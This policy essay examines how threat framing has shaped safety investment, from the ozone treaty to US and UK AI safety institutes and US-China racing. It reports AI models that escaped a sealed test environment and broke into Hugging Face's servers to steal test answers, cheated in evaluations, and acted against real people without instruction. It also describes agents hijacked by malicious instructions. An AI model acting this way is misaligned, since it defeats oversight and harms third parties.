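Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 without a deadly accident to prompt them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would break down ozone, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer, and each chlorine atom could go on to destroy more ozone.

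American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, though Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that they gave up very little. The government banned most of these sprays in 1978. European governments were more sceptical, and Britain had a large CFC manufacturer to protect. Talks on a treaty were deadlocked when scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. The vivid image of a "hole" partly did for ozone protection what a terrorist's face does for counterterrorism.

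DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, once dismissed the theory that they damage the ozone layer as "purely speculative". In 1986, after progress on substitutes, it supported an international freeze on emissions. American companies expected to do well in the market for substitutes, and a treaty would restrict their foreign competitors too. Commercial rivalry favoured safety here because DuPont hoped to sell the safer product.

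Officials in the Reagan administration still disagreed about how far to cut CFCs. Sunstein gives much of the credit for settling the argument to a study by the president's economic advisers, which found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Environmental Protection Agency's estimates, in 1985 dollars, pointed the same way:

| | United States acts alone | All parties to the treaty act |
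|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | $21 billion | $21 billion |

The estimated benefits depend on predictions of cancers as late as 2165, so the exact figures are unreliable. But even if the agency had overestimated them fiftyfold, the United States would have gained by acting alone. It therefore had no reason to cheat, and it needed to trust other countries less than a country in an arms race does. It still wanted a treaty because other countries' emissions were growing, and American controls alone would have prevented little of the ozone loss expected by 2100.

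In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), Reiner Grundmann, who studies science policy, disputed Sunstein's use of this history as a lesson in cost-benefit analysis. The order of events gives some reason to doubt Sunstein's reading. Consumers, Congress and the regulators had all acted in the 1970s, and DuPont changed its position before the economists' study appeared. The study probably had more effect on the size of the cuts than on whether they happened at all.

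The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. It gave poorer countries ten more years and, later, money to help them switch. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate the main CFCs. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent.

### Pandemics and climate change

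A visible disaster does not always produce a strong safety regime. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over a decade to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress funded little of it. Congress had funded biodefence far more readily after the anthrax letters, which killed five people. The contrast suggests that a deliberate attack can attract money that a far deadlier natural event cannot. But Congress had just spent trillions of dollars on the pandemic itself, and arguments over lockdowns and vaccines had made pandemic policy partisan.

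Pandemic preparedness also lacks most of what helped aviation. No company is liable for a virus that emerges in a market, and a health ministry does not lose customers when another country's surveillance is poor. Preparation is expensive too, because governments must pay for factories, stockpiles and trained staff that may sit idle for decades.

Sunstein attributes much of the American resistance on climate change to the perceived cost of cutting emissions. In a 2008 response, the lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein's comparison with ozone played down important differences between the problems. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than spray cans, which makes the price of substitutes a useful test of Sunstein's explanation. Solar panels became about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and countries then installed them far faster than before, without any new enemy. Subsidies also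 helped, and cheaper panels have not yet brought global emissions down as the ozone treaty did for CFCs.

| | Visible harm | Liability | Shared reputation | Cheap remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Frequent crashes in its early decades | Strong | Strong | Often |
| Nuclear power | Rare but famous accidents | Limited by law | Very strong | Cheap compared with closure |
| Ozone layer | The Antarctic hole | Weak | Weak | Yes |
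| Pandemics | Severe, but decades apart | Almost none | Weak | No |
| Climate change | Mostly gradual | Disputed in court | Weak | Increasingly |

### When the first accident may be too large

Aviation could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left the industry able to improve. Suppose engineers will discover a new technology's faults only through ten accidents, each with a 5 percent chance of being a catastrophe from which nobody can recover. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe in all ten is about 60 percent (0.95^10).

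Liability has a similar limit. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $10 billion in damage or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the larger disaster. An insurer might demand more care, but only if it could estimate the risk and afford to cover the damage.

Reporting near misses lets engineers learn before anyone dies, if the near misses resemble the catastrophe and somebody acts on the reports. The ozone scientists did even better by working out the danger from basic chemistry. Most governments weren't ready to listen until eleven years later, after a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but the damage was slow enough to allow for that delay.

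## How threat framing has changed investment in AI safety

AI had a serious near miss in July 2026 that involved no adversary. During an internal test, OpenAI's models reportedly found an unknown flaw in another company's software, escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test answers. Much of the political debate that month was about China. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which could compete with leading American models, and share prices fell. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing were quarrelling over who may have which models and neglecting what the models do. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, but this would not have prevented the break-in, because the models responsible ran in an American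 data centre for an American company.

### Four things money can buy

Money for "AI safety" can pay for alignment research (getting AI systems to behave as intended) and at least three other kinds of work. One is testing for dangerous abilities, such as how much a model could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. Another is protecting models from theft, mostly by guarding their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without permission. A third is assessing how capable rivals' models are and where they fail.

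An adversary makes security and assessments of rivals much more attractive investments, since both would be nearly pointless without one. It also gives governments a reason to test whether a model could help hackers or terrorists. Alignment research gains the least, because a model that deceives its own developer is a domestic problem, and a published method for preventing this would help Chinese developers as much as American ones.

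The categories overlap, though, and tests designed with attackers in mind can reveal alignment failures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. According to its list of work, AISI later disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why one model, Mythos 5, had attacked software that other people rely on, even though no one had told it to.

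### The two institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, which China attended. The United States announced its own institute the same week and put it inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The American institute's 2024 strategy was to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and build cooperation between institutions. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

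Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The minister responsible told Parliament in a statement that "Security" better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. CDO Magazine reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Both governments therefore distanced themselves from work on speech and bias at least as much as from work on accidents.

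By October 2026 the American centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is mostly about security and competition and does not mention alignment. The centre tests for risks to national security such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, compares American and "adversary" systems, and looks for back doors in foreign ones. It also works to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

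CAISI's actual work has been somewhat broader. In May 2026 it and its parent agency brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. The workshop followed from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. A plan to beat China can evidently include accident prevention, though including it doesn't guarantee funding.

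### Little extra money in Washington

Threat framing gave CAISI new duties but hardly any new money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* reports that funding was the same in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the budget did not change when the center was renamed. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, gives a higher figure of $15 million, which is still small for an agency responsible for tracking the world's most advanced AI.

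At a congressional hearing in January 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

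Sputnik, by contrast, brought NASA a great deal of money. The difference may be partly because private companies are already building American AI, so politicians who want to beat China can do so by leaving the companies alone. Testing is also unlikely to produce a victory that voters can watch on television.

| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
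| Later names | CAISI (2025), CAISSI (2026) | AI Security Institute (2025) |
| Annual budget in 2026 | About $10 million | About $80 million |
| Models in published tests before renaming | American | American |
| Models in published tests after renaming | Chinese, with American ones for comparison | American and Chinese |
| Work on unintended behaviour after renaming | Guidance on incidents and on cheating in tests | Alignment grants, control research, investigations |

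### What CAISI published about Chinese models

NIST's list of CAISI's work since June 2025 includes several evaluations of particular models, all Chinese. Publishing such evaluations was one of CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

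Some of the findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* would be useful to anyone choosing a model, in any country, and DeepSeek's engineers can use them to repair their models. When AI agents came across malicious instructions while doing a job for a user, those using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than those using the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

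Other evaluations mainly measured who was ahead. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of solving the task depends on the difference. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives DeepSeek's model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving the same task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

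The political framing does not seem to have determined CAISI's results. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, although its 2025 evaluation had presented DeepSeek as the more expensive choice. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and possibly harder to hijack than earlier Chinese models.

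UK AISI joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3 that July. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores compare the models' hacking skill, not the danger of their public versions.

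Americans can learn little from reports like these about accidents with American models. In the race models, knowing a rival's position can make a race either safer or more dangerous. An eight-month lead could be a reason to spend a few months on safety or to protect the lead.

### A dispute about publishing

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. That month President Trump also ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the country's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

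Rivalry with China gave the White House a reason for secrecy, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American AI, and he welcomed the NSA's expertise. He still wanted CAISI to keep publishing, partly because its reports showed the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and warned businesses about their security flaws.

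The Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and later entries on NIST's list include an item about a Chinese model released in August, guidance on handling incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The missing publications may be reports on new American models, which would be the more worrying gap for safety. In August the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not made the framework public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

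The Associated Press found that officials at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with CAISI's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money.

### Britain's alignment money

UK AISI expanded its alignment work after the government changed its label from safety to security in February 2025, so such a change does not always displace safety research. In July 2025 it launched The Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers up to £1 million each. The first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. UK AISI also published all four posts in its "control" category, which covers methods for preventing harm from an AI system that may not share its developers' aims, after the renaming. It has tested whether models would sabotage safety research and how well companies' internal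 monitors catch misbehaviour.

Some of the £27 million came from companies and charities. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A company can pay for shared research like this without giving up much of its lead.

Threats have nevertheless become the main public argument for spending. In October 2026, after several incidents in which models misbehaved during tests, the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million. It said the economy would benefit from AI only if the country could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury likewise promised to keep the country "safe from threats". So the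 models' misbehaviour helped to raise the money, though ministers mostly described its purpose as protection against attacks.

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts about two-thirds of a £621 million funding package as security spending, including £70 million for a centre that looks for software flaws and £60 million for a "cyber shield". But such totals cannot show how much goes to alignment, because an institute with "Security" in its name also funds alignment research.

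Britain and the United States had the same potential adversaries and renamed their AI safety institutes within four months of each other, yet only the British one became a major funder of alignment research. The British institute started with far more money, and Britain has no large AI company of its own, since London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American firm. The United States also changed presidents in 2025, and in both countries models became much more capable and began to cause incidents. No study separates the effect of threat framing from these other factors, so the British case shows only that a government can use security language and still fund alignment research.

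### What companies spend

The leading AI companies generally do not publish what they spend on protecting their model weights, so most of the evidence concerns their security measures. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and proposes five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand the best-resourced state hackers, and companies could not reach it without help from governments.

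In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard with more than 100 security controls, because it could not rule out that its new model would help people make biological weapons. The adversary was an unnamed criminal or terrorist, and Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which makes theft slow because the files are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it, long enough for somebody to notice.

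A named rival probably had more influence at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had tightened its security after DeepSeek released a competitive model that January. OpenAI restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks and kept some systems off the internet. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying its models by training on their answers. These measures would do little to prevent that kind of copying.

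One well-known figure for investment in alignment research comes from OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later the company broke up its alignment team, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he resigned that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The breakup came eight months before DeepSeek alarmed Washington, so commercial competition is a much better explanation than fear of China.

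OpenAI and Anthropic have more recently committed to together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new national laboratory in Britain that uses AI against biological threats. This is many times OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project, another of its recent commitments in Britain. These resources may largely be access to the companies' own models, which costs them less than giving the same amount in cash.

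### Distillation

Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company can collect those answers as an ordinary customer, by opening many accounts and asking millions of questions. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web.

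How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is uncertain. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is common in the industry and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

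A company wants to stop any competitor from copying its product, but when the competitor is foreign, this commercial problem becomes a matter for intelligence agencies. The obvious remedies are to check customers' identities, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and share evidence between companies. Identity checks could also catch criminals, so they would be useful even if China were not a threat. None of these measures would have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face's servers seven weeks earlier.

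Distillation matters for safety because a copy may learn the original's abilities without its refusals. Anyone who runs an openly available model can also remove its safeguards. In tests, CAISI found that recent Chinese models would help with hacking, but it did not show that distillation was the reason.

Developers' fear of being copied can also make their models harder for outsiders to check. Advanced models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can sometimes find signs of deception in it. Competitors can also use that text to train their own models. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Its own staff could still monitor the reasoning, but independent researchers saw only a summary.

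### Rules written without a foreign enemy

Several recent laws address AI accidents without relying on a rival as justification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will evade its developer's control while the company is using it internally. Developers must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, a requirement that evidently didn't depend on a threat from China.

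| Law | Main requirements | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |
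| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The EU AI Act deals with threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

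These laws mostly require companies to disclose and manage risks, and set no minimum for safety spending. A company could publish a thorough framework and still keep its alignment team small. The Illinois audits may affect budgets more, because they cost money and auditors can compare what a company promised with what it did. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls them the first audits any American state has required of large AI developers.

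American opponents of AI regulation have often argued that it would help China. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the United States would win by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style regulation. House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, describing a race with adversaries for supremacy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as protection from inconsistent and costly state rules.

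After the incidents of summer 2026, politicians continued to cite competition with China when discussing AI regulation. Asked that September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but called losing the lead to China a national security threat. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports both men's remarks. It appeared in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which has an obvious interest in the subject, but it took the remarks from Reuters and Axios.

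Supporters reply that the rules ask for little more than the leading companies already do. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the proposed ten-year ban too blunt and argued for a national transparency standard. The cost looks small. If compliance took 20 people at $500,000 each per year, it would cost $10 million a year, or 2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the California and New York laws, and a tiny share for the largest developers. Supporters also point out that China regulates its own AI companies and requires them to register many public services with the government.

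Opponents have a better case when they object that state laws are inconsistent. Having to report the same incident within 72 hours in one state and 15 days in another does not make a company safer. But that is a reason to pass a single national law, and so far the China argument has helped opponents attack the state laws, while Congress has not passed a replacement.

Rules can also weaken without a hostile rival. In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because European companies and governments worried about costs and competitiveness. These companies compete with American as well as Chinese firms.

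### What the public makes of the race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested race framing in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. One group read a nationalist message about keeping ahead, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read about humanity's common interests, and a control group read no message. All then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

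Most of the messages had little effect. Reading about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for military investment, but the nationalist message did not noticeably increase it. Support for military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation, so many people saw no contradiction between the two. However, the experiment took place more than four years before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and one short text is a much weaker influence than years of speeches.

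In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness against China, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question did not mention China winning the AI race, and people might have answered differently if it had.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a better method for studying trade-offs, a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Researchers then work out from these choices how much each feature matters. On average, participants in seven countries preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group that includes both of the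 main rivals.

This makes it hard to blame public opinion for the American government's reluctance to regulate. But the experiment varied the features of policies, not whether people had just read that their country was in a race. Of these three studies, only Zhang and Dafoe's varied the framing, and its questions covered military investment and cooperation, not spending on safety.

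## Racing, slowing down and talking: the United States and China on AI

Some of the people who worry most about AI accidents also insist that the United States must stay ahead of China. They see no contradiction, because they think a lead would give developers time to be careful.

### The argument from a lead

Suppose two countries are building the same dangerous technology and one is more careful. If the careful country is behind, it must either rush or let the other decide how safe the first powerful version will be. If it is a year ahead, it can spend most of that year on safety and still finish first. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made an influential version of this argument, saying that developers would need a comfortable American lead to have time for safety work at the most dangerous stage.

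Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may be its most interesting advocate, because he also wants to slow down. In January 2026 he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries all stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, since nobody could enforce a promise to stop. By September he thought the democracies could slow down, but only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He expects the Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He also thinks that even if those projects avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

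The size of the lead limits how much extra time American companies can gain by slowing down. In May 2026 the American government's testing centre put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind the best American ones. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies at full speed, an eight-month lead would last sixteen months, during which the Americans would make eight months' progress. At three-quarters speed it would last thirty-two months, during which they would make twenty-four months' progress. In both cases, the Americans would have eight months more than if they had made the same progress at full speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for "an extra year or two", which on these figures his own rule would not allow unless China slowed down too.

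American companies could slow down for longer if Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying them. If the Chinese companies slowed down half as much as the Americans did, the same lead would last sixteen months. American officials who blame distillation for China's progress are therefore also implying, perhaps unintentionally, that a slowdown would reduce the American lead less than people fear.

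For the American lead to improve safety, developers also have to spend the extra time on safety work. OpenAI broke up its alignment team in 2024, when the lead looked larger than it does now. One reason may be that American companies also compete with each other, so one that pauses for three months may stay ahead of DeepSeek but fall behind an American rival.

### Why both countries can feel behind

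Chinese officials can use the same reasoning. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and lead it to arm itself. Bauschard thinks a large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

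In public, both sides sound more confident than this. President Trump says the United States is ahead. In July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. But each country can find a measure on which it is behind. Bauschard points out that one country may have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. China also lacks the most advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. An official who wants to move faster can therefore choose the comparison that makes their country look worst, much as American politicians did with the missile gap.

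Several recent papers, including those by Abiri and by Rendall and colleagues, argue that restraint would serve each country's own interests. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the main reason to race, the prospect that superintelligent AI would give its owner decisive military power, is also a reason not to race. They argue that a rival might go to war to stop a country from building such a system, and that the system might escape its owner's control.

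A simple example shows when restraint is worthwhile. Suppose outright victory is worth 1 to a country, a safe outcome shared with its rival is worth 0.8, and either a disaster or the rival's victory is worth 0. If one country races while the other holds back, the racer gets 1 − p on average, where p is the chance that racing ends in disaster. If p is above 20 percent, that is less than 0.8, so neither country would gain by breaking a joint slowdown. But if its rival is racing anyway, a country that holds back gets 0, while one that races gets (1 − p)/2 on average, assuming each is equally likely to win. Each will therefore race unless it trusts the other to hold back. Greater enmity also makes a shared outcome less attractive. If that outcome were worth only 0.5, a joint slowdown would be stable only if the chance of disaster were above 50 percent.

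Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It is more hopeful than the usual picture of an arms race, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. But it depends on both governments believing the danger is high and each being able to see what the other is doing.

### September 2026

Amodei published his call to slow down on September 12. He gave two reasons, neither of them about China: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers.

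His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified.

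*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development.

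Trump's reply that America had to stay ahead of China was partly a version of the argument from a lead. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he suggested winning would help to deal with the risks. But he also denied that the risks were serious. On September 14 he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was speaking at a conference, and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. Someone who believes this has reason to reject a slowdown even without a rival, so Trump's decision is weaker evidence of China's influence than his reply suggests.

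David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, asked why the companies needed anyone's permission to slow down. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. His challenge is reasonable, but in Gan's model a laboratory that slows down alone achieves little, which may explain why a company would want an agreement first. Sacks also told the companies that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability helped make aviation safer without an adversary.

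Three months earlier, in June, the White House had banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, Garekar reports, because it feared that people could get round their safeguards against hacking. It used export control law, since no federal law dealt specifically with AI safety. The administration was evidently willing to stop an American product over a security problem, even during a race with China.

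*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing also dismissed the American calls to slow down. That same weekend, China's minister of state security published an essay describing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime. The dismissal gives some support to Amodei's warning that authoritarian governments would keep going. But Beijing was responding to a proposal from American companies that the US president had rejected. It might answer differently if Washington offered a mutual slowdown and a way to verify it.

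### Three meetings and one channel

After Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

When Xi visited Washington in late September, he and Trump set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The two governments did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to report or what they would tell each other. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according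 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to a Chinese state media account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. It is less clear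 whether officials held a separate session of the new Dialogue, since neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's description of the trip mentions one.

The most definite result was an agreement between the presidents, reported by Bessent, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes somewhat further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump told reporters that he and Xi also wanted "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls the military agreement "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. It also requires very little of companies. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

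Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Safety work in China

The claim that Chinese developers will ignore safety was easier to defend a year ago. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a published safety report from the developer. In the autumn of 2026 several leading companies did more:

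| Company | What it did | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests of severe risks | Accidents and misuse |
| DeepSeek | Paid outsiders to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Loss of control |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Misuse |
| Zhipu | Reviewed GLM 5.3's security and released its weights in stages | Misuse |
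| Alibaba | Added safeguards and kept its more powerful model closed | Mostly misuse |

Some of these measures may have other motives. A company that keeps its best model closed can also charge for it.

Moonshot's is the easiest to measure. The company left material about cyberattacks out of its model's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web. This was a real sacrifice, but the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33 percent, so it was more dangerous in this respect. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and anyone with enough skill and data can try to train the missing ability back in. The cut doesn't seem to have hurt the company much commercially. By early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the openly available models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

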